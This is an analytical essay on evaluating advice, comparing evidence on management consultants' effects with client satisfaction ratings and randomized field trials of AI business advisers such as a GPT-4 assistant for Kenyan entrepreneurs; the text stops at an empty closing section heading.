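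In the legitimation account, managers have already made up their minds and hire consultants to win over the board or the staff. One consultant in the survey said clients use the process to reach agreement faster and then present their conclusions more convincingly. The study does not directly test this account. A firm that had already decided to reorganise would show the same rise in productivity whether the consultants wrote the plan or only endorsed it.

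According to the third account, consultants help shift income, typically from workers to managers and shareholders. The Belgian data fit this account worst. Wages rose, labour's share of value added didn't fall, and clients relied less on temporary agency workers. Some workers may still have lost out, since average pay also rises when the lowest-paid people leave. Income could also have moved from shareholders to managers without showing up in the wage figures, because Belgian executives usually invoice their employers through personal management companies instead of being on the payroll.

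The survey of 70 academics who study productivity and management and 37 current or former consultants found large differences between the two groups' opinions of the three accounts. Among the consultants, 79% agreed that consulting raises productivity and helps firms grow, compared with 51% of the academics. Only 10% of consultants agreed with the income-shifting account, compared with 45% of academics. Most respondents in both groups agreed with the legitimation account (52% of consultants and 64% of academics), although the data can provide the least evidence about it.

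The academics' numerical forecasts were mostly closer to the estimates than the consultants'. The consultants overestimated the effect on revenue, expecting a 15% rise, and expected a 13% rise in total factor productivity. Both figures lie well outside the 95% intervals. The consultants' forecasts for wages and dismissals were better than the academics'.

One reason may be that they seldom find out. The survey asked consultants which performance measures their contracts usually contain, and 26% said there were typically none. This is a share of consultants, not of engagements, but it suggests that many contracts lack formal targets. Cost reduction was the most common target, named by 39%, followed by revenue growth at 26% and profit margin at 23%. A client can check a cost target within months, but the result does little to show whether the strategy was right.

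### Hospitals in England and the United States

Studies of hospitals have found less favourable results for consultants. In *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues examined between 120 and 128 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run acute hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS), from 2009/10 to 2012/13. The average trust spent £1.2 million a year on consulting. The researchers measured efficiency by total spending per bed and by an official cost index, on which 100 means that a trust treats its mix of patients at the national average cost and 110 means 10% above that. Their regressions controlled for the previous year's efficiency, the trust's size and activity, local costs and several other differences.

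Trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient on both measures. Average consulting spending was associated with unit costs about 1% higher on the cost index. The result held when the researchers used the previous year's spending to allow for advice that takes time to work.

The paper puts the loss at about £880 for every £100,000 spent on consultants, and newspapers and trade sites repeated figures of that size. The paper's own tables imply a loss about a thousand times larger. They give costs in thousands of pounds per bed, so the coefficient of 0.0117 means that £100,000 of consulting is associated with an extra £1,170 per bed. An average trust has 751 beds, so the total is about £880,000. At average consulting spending, the extra cost is £10.6 million a year, or 3.6% of the trust's budget. This agrees with a later article by Sturdy and Kirkpatrick, which reports that trusts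 became 3.5 to 8% less efficient.

The corrected figure is more alarming but also harder to believe as an effect of advice, because it would mean that each pound spent on consultants caused nearly nine pounds of waste. It seems more likely that trusts hire consultants when something expensive is going on, such as a merger or a troubled building project, and that the regression estimate includes some of that expense.

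Alan Leaman, chief executive of the Management Consultancies Association, the industry's trade body, made a similar objection. He argued that the least efficient trusts use consultants most because they need the most help, and that good projects can raise spending at first and bring benefits later (*Higher consulting spending makes NHS trusts less efficient, study suggests*, Consultancy.uk, 2018). At a public debate with the researchers, which the consultant Simon Davey wrote up, Leaman also said that the spending figures were crude and included contractors and interim chief executives. If so, the figures partly measure staff shortages.

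Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and Veronesi replied in the *Health Service Journal* that their statistical methods had dealt with reverse causation and that it was "really NOT an issue". That is too confident. They had found that poor efficiency did not predict later consulting spending, which weakens the simplest version of the objection. But adjusting for last year's costs cannot solve the problem if managers hire consultants because they expect higher costs next year. In the original paper, they were more cautious and said that their tests fell short of proving causation.

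The trade body also complained that the study ignored quality of care. The researchers did test whether consulting spending was related to patients' ratings of their treatment and found no significant relationship, though these ratings are only one measure of quality.

An American study used a design closer to the Belgian one. *Changes in Nonprofit Hospitals' Finances, Operations, and Quality of Care* (Bruch, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 306 nonprofit hospitals that hired management consultants for the first time between 2010 and 2022 with 513 similar hospitals that hired none. The researchers found the contracts in tax filings, where nonprofits must list their five largest outside contracts above $100,000. More than a fifth of all nonprofit hospitals hired management consultants during the period, spending at least $7.8 billion in total, or $15.7 million each on average.

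Fierce Healthcare's *For nonprofit hospitals, pricey management consultants haven't yielded better performances* reports that none of nine financial measures changed significantly relative to the comparison hospitals, and neither did death rates for heart attack, pneumonia or stroke. Average staff pay fell slightly, and more stroke patients returned to hospital within 30 days. With more than twenty outcomes tested, one or two such differences would be likely by chance alone. In UChicago Medicine's *Nonprofit hospitals spend billions on management consultants with no clear effect*, Joseph Bruch says consultants may produce neither the efficiencies they promise nor the harms critics fear.

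Selection is a problem here too, because the hospitals that hired consultants had lower operating margins on average than those that didn't. Bruch and colleagues add that the effects may be too small to detect, or that the consultants may mostly have endorsed what the hospitals would have done anyway. About a third of the 108 contracts whose purpose the researchers could establish were also not mainly meant to improve finances, so an average over all the hospitals may dilute whatever each contract achieved.

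Vedat Verter, a professor of management analytics, suggests another explanation in Smith School of Business' *The Consultant Conundrum for Hospital Leaders*. Hospitals have several professions, unions and layers of governance that can block a plan, so the study may have measured how badly hospitals carry out advice. This makes little difference to the buyer, because money spent on good advice is still lost if the client can't carry it out, but it matters to anyone applying the result elsewhere. The Belgian study excluded the government sector and non-market services, so both sets of findings can be right.

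### Repeat business

When outcomes are hard to measure, a client's decision to hire the same kind of adviser again might seem better evidence of the advice's value. The client knows things about the work that aren't in tax records, and it is spending its own money.

Clients may renew consulting contracts even when the advice hasn't helped. The University of Bristol's *Research finds NHS’ use of management consultants is a harmful habit* describes a second study of English hospitals by the same group, which found that high past spending on consultants predicted high spending later, even though efficiency had not improved. A shortage of managers didn't explain the habit, because the biggest users had relatively more of them. The researchers point instead to the consulting firms' prestige, their close relationships with managers and the appeal of extra help at short notice. Some hospital trusts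 may simply have had long projects that needed advice every year, but renewals for that reason don't show whether the advice worked either.

Rules also affect how much advice clients buy. From 2015, the trusts in the worst financial trouble needed their regulator's approval for any consulting contract above £50,000. By early 2018, the regulator reported that annual spending on consultants had fallen by £150 million since 2013, and it attributed the fall partly to its controls. The drop in spending therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the advice had become less useful.

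In Belgium most clients stopped buying after a year, but this is hard to interpret because a firm may leave either because the advice was poor or because it solved the problem. Repeat purchase is a weaker test of strategic advice than of a restaurant, because a strategy client usually has to decide whether to return before the results are in, while a diner has already eaten the meal. Renewal is even weaker evidence for an AI adviser that costs a small fraction of a consultant's fee, because a client might renew it just for help with slides and summaries.

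### Fees that depend on results

Consultants who are paid by results lose money if their advice fails, but their fee reveals the value of the advice only if the contract compares the result with what would have happened without the advice. The best comparison available is normally last year's figures. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that public bodies in particular tend to pay consultants for time and materials rather than for results.

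Suppose a consultancy earns 10% of any fall in a client's costs. Costs fall by €5 million, but €4 million of that would have been saved anyway because energy prices dropped. The consultancy earns €500,000 and can advertise savings of €5 million, five times what it achieved. A consultancy that can choose its clients will also prefer those whose costs are about to fall, so a good record under such contracts may reflect skill at picking clients.

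The event that triggers an adviser's fee matters as much as the baseline, because it may not be the result the client cares about. A bank that advises the buyer in a takeover and is paid only if the deal closes has a strong reason to close it, even if the buyer overpays.

A contract could instead base the fee on the client's profit after five years, compared with similar firms. This would remove much of the bias, but for a single client the fee would depend mostly on luck. An adviser would have to charge a large premium to accept that risk, and most clients would probably prefer to pay by the hour.

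## Client ratings compared with measured results

A satisfaction rating costs almost nothing and can be ready within days of the final presentation, whereas the consulting trials took years. Ratings would be an excellent substitute for trials if the clients who liked their advice most also gained the most from it.

### What clients rate

Clients judge several different things when they call a consulting project a success. Gable (1996), in *A Multidimensional Model of Client Success When Engaging External Consultants*, developed a measure of success from case studies and a survey of clients and consultants on 85 computer system selection projects. The measure covered the consultant's recommendations, the client's learning and the consultant's performance, and the data suggested six distinct dimensions of success. A single overall score would hide cases where a client learned a great deal from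 a consultant but rejected the recommendation.

Haverila, Bateman and Naumann (2011), in *The drivers of customer satisfaction in strategic consulting engagements*, analysed answers from 57 senior executives. Satisfaction depended on the consultants' own characteristics, their focus on the customer, project management, enterprise considerations, and value as the executives saw it.

Formal assessments seem to be rare. Varga-Toldi and Veres, in *Utility Attributes and Quality Dimensions of Management Consulting Projects*, interviewed 15 people at large banks and seven at consulting firms. The banks seldom set precise criteria in advance, partly because project scope kept changing, and they largely neglected official reviews. They usually reached an informal yes or no, such as "we never want to work with them again". This fits the Belgian survey, in which a quarter of consultants said their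 contracts typically contained no performance measures.

Clients' criteria also changed during a project. At first they cared whether the consultants understood the problem, and later they looked at the quality of the work and how much knowledge the consultants passed on. They weighed the benefits only after the project had ended. The more senior managers were more sensitive to benefits for themselves and their own units, which do not necessarily help the company.

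None of these three studies checked clients' satisfaction against their companies' later results. The studies of Belgian firms and of hospitals measured results but not satisfaction, because tax filings and accounts don't record whether the client was pleased. So neither group of studies shows whether satisfaction with strategy consulting is related to performance.

The closest evidence concerns design consultants, whom companies hire to develop new products. Palm (2011), in *Understanding Success and Failure in Outsourced Product Development*, surveyed people involved in 134 such projects and found that client satisfaction correlated highly with most measures of success. This is the best evidence for using client ratings to judge how consulting projects turn out. A design client can examine the prototype and see whether the product reaches the market, so it has more to base its opinion on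 than a client with a ten-year plan.

Even so, the correlation doesn't show that satisfied clients gained more from the consultant. A strong company may launch a successful product, and be pleased, with or without outside designers. Much of the data on success also came from surveys, so respondents who liked the consultants may have rated everything higher. Palm found that most measures of success depended little on when he asked, but strongly on the respondent's seniority and how much anonymity he offered. He could also predict up to 36% of the variation in satisfaction from facts known before a project began. Some of those facts may affect the value of the work, but a consultant can probably get good ratings by picking the right projects, without giving better advice.

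### Ratings in randomized trials

Training programmes allow a stricter test because some have admitted people at random, so researchers can compare participants' ratings with a measured effect. The US Job Training Partnership Act programme offered disadvantaged people classroom courses, subsidised work placements and help with finding a job. In the late 1980s, a trial at 16 sites randomly assigned 20,601 applicants to the programme or to a control group. About 18 months later, interviewers asked participants whether the programme had helped them get a job or perform better in one. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2012) compares their answers with the programme's effects on earnings over those 18 months. The intervals given here are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

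| Group | Said the programme helped | Estimated effect on earnings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult men | 63% | +$538 | −$205 to +$1,281 |
| Adult women | 65% | +$751 | +$288 to +$1,214 |
| Young men | 67% | −$777 | −$1,685 to +$131 |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 | −$623 to +$534 |

Only adult women clearly earned more because of the programme. Young men, whose earnings may well have fallen, were slightly more likely than adult women to say that it had helped.

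Four averages are too few to show whether ratings track results, so the researchers also estimated how much different kinds of participant had gained. One method used the trial to work out how the effect varied with people's background, and then gave each participant the effect predicted for someone like them. The researchers fitted this equation:

predicted effect = a + b × rating

Here the rating is 1 if the participant said the programme had helped and 0 otherwise. If people who gained more gave better ratings, b should be positive. The researchers estimated b 64 times, using eight measures of work and earnings, four groups of people and two sets of background characteristics. The estimate was positive 25 times and negative 35 times. Only five estimates were significant at the 5% level, and three of those were negative. Chance alone would produce about three significant estimates.

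The other method assumed that the programme did not change anyone's rank in the distribution of earnings. Under that assumption, the effect on a person in the middle of the programme group is the difference between the median earnings of the two groups. The correlation between ratings and effects was 0.77 among adult women, close to zero among adult men, and negative among young men and young women. The adult women may have judged the programme by their pay rather than by its effect. Higher earners tended to give better ratings, and among adult women they also gained more, so judging by pay would have produced the same pattern.

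The 2006 draft of *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* by Smith, Whalley and Wilcox reports that the people at the bottom of the earnings distribution had earned nothing in the 18 months since they entered the trial. More than half of them, in each of the four groups, still said the programme had helped them get a job or perform better in one.

The participants may not have been wrong. Some may have been thinking of jobs they expected to get later, or of skills that had not yet benefited them. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimates of individual effects are imprecise, and this could hide a real link with the ratings. But the ratings were clearly linked to other things, such as participants' current earnings, so they weren't simply random.

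*Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) extended the comparison to two more trials. Participants' ratings of a supported work programme had essentially no relationship with its effects. Ratings of a Connecticut welfare programme had a modest positive relationship with its effects, particularly among older participants. The Connecticut survey asked whether people went to work sooner than they would have without the programme's time limit on benefits. The researchers suspect that this more specific wording helped, but three trials are too few to be sure.

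These tests favoured ratings in one respect, because respondents judged whether the programme had made a difference. In an ordinary satisfaction survey, clients rate only how good the service was, and a truthful answer can reveal nothing about what would have happened without it.

### Business advice and teaching

Training for entrepreneurs is closer to consulting. Fairlie (2023), in *Evaluating entrepreneurship training*, studied an American trial called Growing America through Entrepreneurship (GATE), which offered free help to a randomly chosen half of 4,197 people who wanted to start or improve a business. The help consisted of classes and one-to-one advice from experienced business consultants on subjects such as marketing, finance and business plans.

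Of those in the offered group who received training, 52% called it very useful and 34% somewhat useful. Many people in the control group found training elsewhere and rated it lower, with 36% calling it very useful and 41% somewhat useful. The offered group was also more likely to say that training had helped with each of 12 aspects of planning and running a business.

The measured results were disappointing. After six months, training had raised business ownership by 13 percentage points, but by 18 months the effect was no longer statistically significant, and after five years ownership in the two groups was almost identical. Fairlie found no significant effect on sales or hiring at any point. He adjusted for training the control group found for itself. However, the offer of training added only about 8.5 hours per person, which may have been too little to change much.

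Someone who looked only at the trained entrepreneurs would have seen business ownership rise by 20 to 25 percentage points. The entrepreneurs saw this change in their own lives, and many had no reason to doubt that the training had caused it. Some of their ratings may also have accurately reflected benefits that a count of new businesses would miss, such as an adviser talking someone out of opening a restaurant that was bound to fail.

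Teaching provides a test with a longer delay. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records from the US Air Force Academy, where students cannot choose their professors and must take more advanced courses later. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course received better ratings, but those students tended to do worse in the courses that followed. Both the ratings and the introductory results were therefore misleading about how well students had been prepared for later courses. Similarly, a client's high rating of strategic advice could match first-year profit and still be misleading about the advice's long-term value.

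### Asking what would have happened otherwise

If ordinary ratings leave out the counterfactual, evaluators can ask about it directly. David McKenzie did this in *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?* (2016), which studied entrants in a Nigerian business plan competition whose winners received an average of $50,000. According to the World Bank, the organisers drew 729 of the winners at random from 1,841 semi-finalists, so the losers' results show what would have happened to those winners without the money. McKenzie asked both groups to imagine the opposite result and estimate their chance of running a firm, how many people they would employ and their monthly sales.

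McKenzie, in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, found that winning a business plan competition raised the chance of having a firm with at least ten workers by more than 20 percentage points. The winners still overestimated how much it had helped them stay in business and grow. The losers judged fairly well how winning would have affected their chance of running a firm, but greatly overestimated how much the money would have helped them grow.

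The answers also did not show which groups of entrants had gained most, so an evaluator could not correct for the exaggeration by reducing every estimate by the same proportion. This is a serious problem for anyone using clients' estimates to choose between advisers or to decide which firms should get advice. However, the Nigerian prize was money, and its effect may be easier or harder to judge than the effect of advice.

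A trial in Nairobi produced much better answers. *A Firm of One's Own* (Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues, 2023) followed 905 young women who had applied for help starting a business. The trial randomly assigned them to a franchise programme, a cash grant of about $239 or a control group. The franchise programme offered training, equipment for a salon or food cart, and a mentor who visited every few weeks.

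In the second year, the researchers asked women in the two treatment groups to imagine 100 similar applicants who had got into their programme and 100 who had not, and to say how many in each hundred were now running a business. The difference between the two answers gives the woman's belief about the programme's effect. On average, women in the franchise group believed the programme had raised self-employment by 12.3 percentage points, and the trial's estimate was 11.2. Women in the grant group believed the increase was 10.6 points, and the estimate was 12.3. Their beliefs about paid work for others were also close to the estimates.

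The same women did badly when they had to think about themselves. On average, those in the franchise group put their own chance of self-employment without the programme at 39.9%. In fact, 36.1% of the group were self-employed, so the effect implied by their answers was:

36.1 − 39.9 = −3.8 percentage points

Their answers, taken at face value, meant that the programme had discouraged them from starting businesses. They put the figure for similar women outside the programme at 25.9%, close to the 24.3% in the control group, so nearly all of the error came from judging what they themselves would have done without the programme. Brudevold-Newman and colleagues attribute this error to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that what happened was always likely. A woman who now runs a salon finds it hard to imagine that she might not have opened one. The effect was much less clear among women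 who received only the grant.

The accurate answers show that participants can know a lot about a programme, but a company would struggle to copy the method. The women probably knew others in the neighbourhood who had and hadn't received help, and it is easy to see whether a neighbour runs a food cart. A chief executive cannot look at 100 similar companies that decided against the same merger. The questions were also about whether women had work, not how much they earned, and by the second year most of the programme's effect on income had disappeared. Finally, the accurate figure was an average over hundreds of women, while a consultant's client usually has only its own opinion.

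### Why satisfaction and value differ

Clients cannot see what would have happened without the advice, so the easiest comparison is with their own past. In the job-training trial, Smith and colleagues found that people whose earnings had risen were often more likely to credit the programme. But people tend to enter such programmes just after their earnings have dropped, so some would have recovered anyway. Likewise, some firms that hire a consultant after a terrible year would have recovered without one.

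People can even misremember where they started. Smith and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Conway and Ross that randomly assigned students to a study-skills course that didn't work. The students rated their ability after the course about the same as before, yet reported that they had improved, remembering their earlier ability as worse than they had rated it at the time.

The Nairobi women made the opposite error and overstated how well they would have done without help. Memory can therefore make advice look better or worse than it was, so an evaluator can't correct the ratings by subtracting the same amount from each one.

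People also seem to judge help by what it cost to provide. In the job-training trial, participants who received the most expensive services, classroom training or a subsidised job, were more likely to give a positive rating than those who received the cheapest, help with job searches. The expensive services may have had benefits that earnings don't capture, but Smith and colleagues suspect that many participants assumed costly help works better. If business clients reason the same way, they will overrate a large consulting team and underrate an AI system that gives them the same answer for a few dollars.

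The relationship with the adviser affects ratings too. In the 2006 draft, an adult man's chance of giving a positive rating differed by up to 35 percentage points between sites, after adjusting for background and type of service. The researchers mention friendly and efficient staff as a possible reason, though local job prospects could also matter. Varga-Toldi and Veres conclude that consulting clients decide largely on what they see of the team and how they feel about it. During a strategy project, clients have months of meetings in which to form that feeling, but very little early information about whether the strategy is right.

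Clients who chose and paid for their adviser have a further reason to be generous. A director who persuaded the board to spend €600,000 on consultants is also rating their own decision. The job-training participants and the GATE entrepreneurs paid nothing, so they had no purchase to defend when they gave good ratings, and paying clients may be more biased than they were. There is less direct evidence for this bias than for judging by before-and-after change. But Palm notes that reporting on a project has political and financial consequences for most of the people involved, and anonymity affected his respondents' answers, which suggests that they considered those consequences.

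### What ratings can measure

Clients know first-hand whether the consultants met their deadlines, understood the business and left a plan that the staff could follow. A low rating can therefore be a useful warning, and is probably more informative than a high one. Managers who could not understand a plan are unlikely to have carried it out well, but a plan they loved may still be wrong. The main exception is unwelcome advice, because a founder told to drop the company's original product may give even excellent advice a very low rating.

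Ratings also help predict whether a client will return. Varga-Toldi and Veres found that satisfaction influenced clients' intention to buy again more than the professional quality of the service did. Satisfaction surveys are therefore useful to a consultancy's sales department, and to developers who use similar ratings to train AI systems, whether or not the advice is good.

A client could provide better evidence by recording its own plan before seeing the advice. Suppose the managers write down that they intend to open ten shops in Poland next year. If the adviser recommends the same ten shops, the note shows that the advice mostly confirmed their plan, however delighted they are with it. If the adviser persuades them to open none, the note shows which decision the advice changed, though not whether the change was right. The managers need to write the note beforehand because people easily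 misremember where they started, as the study-skills experiment shows.

More precise questions would also help. Smith and colleagues recommend questions that name a specific outcome and date, state the counterfactual and ask for a number. Brudevold-Newman and colleagues add that respondents should estimate the outcome both with and without the programme. Women in their franchise group underestimated how many people had paid work in both estimates, but the errors largely cancelled out in the difference between the two.

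For strategic advice, the question might be how many of 100 similar retailers would still be profitable in three years if they closed a third of their shops, and how many if they kept them all open. The answers would still be opinions, and nobody has shown that executives answer such questions accurately. Palm's findings suggest asking people at several levels of the company and withholding their names from whoever hired the adviser.

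## Field trials of AI advice

Researchers can test an AI adviser in a randomized trial, as they test consultants, instead of relying on users' opinions of the advice. In the most informative trial so far, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave small business owners in Kenya an AI assistant and measured the effect on their revenue and profit (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*).

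### The Kenyan trial

The researchers recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements. Their businesses ranged from fast-food stalls to poultry farms and earned an average monthly profit of about 19,600 Kenyan shillings, or roughly $120. The median owner was 26 years old and had been in business for a year.

The researchers gave 322 of the business owners, chosen at random, free and unlimited use of an assistant on WhatsApp. It ran on GPT-4, an LLM that OpenAI released in March 2023. The researchers instructed the model to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources and to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. Owners could type a suggestion's number to learn more about it.

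The 318 owners in the control group received links to business training guides. The guides served as a placebo, because both groups got some help and regular reminders to use it. Hardly anyone seems to have used the guides, since only one of the 640 owners mentioned them when describing changes to the business.

The trial lasted about five months, but no one had the assistant for the first three. The results come from four surveys over the next two months, in which owners reported their own weekly and monthly revenue and profit. The researchers combined these four figures into one performance index, measured in standard deviations.

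The assistant's estimated average effect on the index was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so the researchers could not tell whether it had any effect on average. The estimate corresponds to a gain of 3 to 4% in revenue and profit, and the top of the interval to roughly 10 to 14%. IFC's *Upgrading Businesses for More and Modern Jobs* puts the average effect of human support programmes on profits at 6 to 12%, so the trial was too small to show that the assistant was worse than human help.

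Without a control group, the assistant would have looked very effective. According to the online appendix by Otis and colleagues, average monthly profit among owners with the assistant rose from 19,010 to 25,987 shillings, or 37%. In the control group, it rose from 20,097 to 25,699 shillings, or 28%, so most of the growth would have happened anyway. Developers still advertise before-and-after figures like the first one. Educate!, which runs business bootcamps for young people, reports that the incomes of those who used its AI coach rose by 62% from before the bootcamp to after. Without a comparison group, that figure is weak evidence of the coach's effect, particularly since the same people had just attended a bootcamp.

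### Gains for strong businesses, losses for weak ones

The average combines different results for owners whose businesses were already doing well and those whose businesses were not. Otis and colleagues split the sample at the median of the performance index before the trial.

| Group | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
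| Above the median | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +15% |
| Difference | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | |

The estimated gain among stronger businesses is larger in percentage terms than the loss among weaker ones, but the evidence for it is weaker because profits vary much more among stronger businesses. The loss is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the gain is not (p = 0.07). The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reflects this difference in its abstract, which reports a loss of nearly 10% but only that high performers "may have benefited".

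The difference between weaker and stronger businesses is unlikely to be only the kind of chance finding that turns up when researchers split a sample in enough ways. The researchers registered the split by performance in advance, along with only two others, by gender and by previous use of ChatGPT, and neither of those showed a difference. Adjusting for all three tests raises the p-value for the split by performance from 0.01 to 0.03. A few extreme businesses don't explain the result either, since the whole distribution of performance shifted down among weaker businesses and up among stronger ones.

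Self-reported profits are a concern in any trial like this, because people who liked the assistant might exaggerate their results to please the researchers. But such exaggeration is unlikely to explain why the weaker owners reported lower profits than the control group.

The choice of scale is a bigger worry. The researchers had planned four versions of the index, two in plain shillings and two using a transformation similar to a logarithm, which measures proportional changes. The transformed versions gave weaker results, and the researchers argue that the transformation was inappropriate because it exaggerates differences near zero. On that scale, an owner who reported no revenue could end up more than five standard deviations below the average. The objection is statistically sound, but the finding would be more convincing if it held equally well on all four planned measures.

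The size of the difference is probably exaggerated too. The interval in the table implies a standard error of about 0.107, so only an estimated difference of at least 0.21 would have been statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.15, a trial of this size would produce a significant estimate less than a third of the time, and that estimate would be at least 40% too high. Detecting a difference of 0.15 reliably would take some 2,600 owners, about four times as many as in this trial. The trial is reasonable evidence that the assistant helped stronger businesses more than weaker ones, but 15% and 8% are poor forecasts of the next trial's results.

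### What the owners did with the advice

Otis and colleagues used their record of every question and answer to look for the source of the split. The two groups used the assistant in much the same way. About 88% of the weaker owners and 84% of the stronger ones asked at least one question, and the median number of messages was about nine in both groups. A statistical model trained on the questions correctly predicted an owner's group 49.2% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group. A model trained on the assistant's answers did no better.

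The groups differed in the changes they made. In the surveys, about 41% of weaker owners in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among weaker owners with the assistant. Stronger owners with the assistant showed no such increase, but they used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", than stronger owners without it. The researchers interpret this as a sign of changes suited to the particular business. Their MIT Sloan Management Review article, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, gives the example of a car-wash owner who introduced a new detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

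Their explanation is that both groups received a mix of generic and specific suggestions, about two dozen per owner, and the stronger owners chose better among them. A price cut is easy to make, but it reduces profit unless it brings in enough extra customers.

In their February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues explained the split differently. They scored each question by how closely its wording resembled that of a business in serious trouble, and found weak evidence that the weaker owners asked about harder problems (p = 0.10). On that account, the assistant didn't help these owners because no adviser could have rescued a nearly bankrupt business. But similar owners in the control group presumably had similar problems. Hard problems can explain why the advice didn't help, but they can't explain a loss relative to the control group unless the advice also did some harm.

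The later explanation fits the data better, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. They randomized access to the assistant, not which advice owners followed, so they cannot show that discounts and advertising caused the losses. Stronger owners may have had more money to carry out the better ideas. A new trial could test the explanation by giving some weaker owners a version that asks for their costs before it suggests a price cut. If the losses disappeared in that group, the explanation would have much more support.

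Two months is also a short time to judge some of this advice. An owner pays for advertising at once, but new customers may take months to arrive. About 15% of the questions concerned farming, and advice on planting maize in September could not have raised profits by October. About a fifth were about starting a new kind of business. Advice on these questions is the closest to strategic advice and probably takes the longest to pay off. In the Colombian consulting trial, the relative results of the two programmes were still changing after ten years.

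### Adoption as a measure

Whether people follow an AI system's advice can be a misleading substitute for the advice's results, though a tempting one because developers can measure it within days or weeks. A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows this problem. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4. Most received advice about their health, career or relationships, while the control group chatted with the same model about hobbies and interests.

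Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had received personal advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's (a difference of −0.02 on the researchers' scale, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04). Immediately after the conversation, they had felt slightly worse than the people who talked about hobbies, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem.

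The control group's answers cast doubt on the adoption figure. In that group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, although they had talked only about their interests. Some may have followed trivial advice, such as a suggestion to try a new recipe, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Only the extra 16 percentage points among people who discussed a personal problem can be credited to that conversation.

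Comparing people who followed the advice with people who didn't would also have given a wrong answer. Followers' well-being improved more, but the gap was, if anything, larger in the control group, so it doesn't show that the advice worked. People who are ready to change their lives may both follow suggestions and feel better, whatever the suggestions are.

Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little compared with no conversation. Three weeks is also too short for the benefits of a career change to appear. The trial does show that people can follow advice at high rates without measurable benefit.

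If advice affects only the people who follow it, its average value is a simple product:

average value of offering advice = share who follow it × average gain among followers

If 80% of clients follow an adviser's advice and gain an average of 1%, results across all clients rise by 0.8%. If only 30% follow it but they gain an average of 5%, results rise by 1.5%. When the advice makes results worse, higher adoption increases the damage, as may have happened to the weaker businesses in Kenya.

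Measuring adoption is most useful for explaining a disappointing result, because a trial in which nobody followed the advice provides little evidence about whether it was good. Observed behaviour would be better evidence of adoption than people's own reports. MAIA's *AI business coaching* describes an attempt to detect from conversations whether business owners carry out what their AI coach proposes. But even a perfect measure of adoption would not show whether following the advice helped.

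Users in the UK trial also were not much more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% of those whose advice the researchers' software classified as high-stakes said they had followed it. A company cannot assume that its managers will filter out bad advice just because the decision is important.

### Advice that replaces investigation

Even accurate advice can lead to worse decisions if people stop investigating for themselves because of it. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove this for a perfectly rational decision-maker who receives free AI advice and then decides how much further information to buy. Their example is about medical treatment, but the same numbers can describe a firm considering a new market.

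Suppose a firm is considering entering a market that has a 10% chance of booming, a 30% chance of being modest and a 60% chance of being poor. Entering would earn the firm €3 million in a booming market and €1 million in a modest one, but lose €3 million in a poor one. Staying out earns nothing. The firm can do research, which costs more the more uncertainty it removes.

Without AI, it pays the firm to do a fair amount of research. Solving the model shows that the firm would then enter 86% of booming markets, 44% of modest ones and only 1.4% of poor ones. Its average result before research costs, in millions of euros, is:

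0.1 × 0.86 × 3 + 0.3 × 0.44 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.014 × 3 ≈ 0.36

Now an AI adviser tells the firm, with perfect accuracy, whether the market will boom, and nothing else. The firm enters every booming market. When the adviser rules out a boom, a poor market is twice as likely as a modest one, and the most the firm could earn is €1 million. Research is no longer worth its cost, so the firm stays out and misses all the modest markets. Its average result falls to:

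0.1 × 3 = 0.30

The decisions are about 18% worse, although the advice was free and never wrong.

More informative advice does not necessarily solve the problem. If the adviser gives its report on booms in only some cases and is silent in the rest, reporting more often gives the firm more information but steadily lowers the average result, from 0.36 to 0.30. If the adviser then starts to reveal the exact kind of market in a growing share of cases, the result rises again. It passes the level without AI when that share reaches about 21%, and reaches 0.60 when the adviser always reveals the market. An AI adviser can therefore be worse than a less informative one if its advice discourages research but is not good enough to replace it.

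Whether the firm in the example is worse off depends on who bears the research costs. Without AI, it spends an average of €0.24 million on research and has a net result of €0.12 million. With AI, it spends nothing on research and keeps €0.30 million. If the client's result includes research costs, the advice was valuable. But if the AI mainly saves a manager's own time and effort, shareholders lose, because they bear the losses from worse decisions and gain little from the manager's lighter workload. In another example from Chen and colleagues, with a different kind of research cost, even the net result falls.

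The theorem shows that this kind of harm is possible, not how often it happens. It cannot happen when there are only two possible states of the world, such as a good market and a bad one, but few strategic decisions are that simple. In the Kenyan surveys, owners reported whether they had visited competitors or talked to customers about what they wanted, along with other management practices such as bookkeeping and advertising. The assistant had no detectable effect on the combined score. Because the score covered all of these practices, it could hide a fall in the owners' own research.

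A possible parallel comes from medicine, where Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) report in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that chatbots were less helpful than search engines to members of the public making medical decisions. They attribute this to inaccurate and inconsistent answers, so the finding doesn't show that people stopped looking too soon. A trial of strategic advice could test whether managers stop looking too soon when they use AI by recording how many customers they interviewed and how many alternatives they costed, with and without it.

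### Later trials

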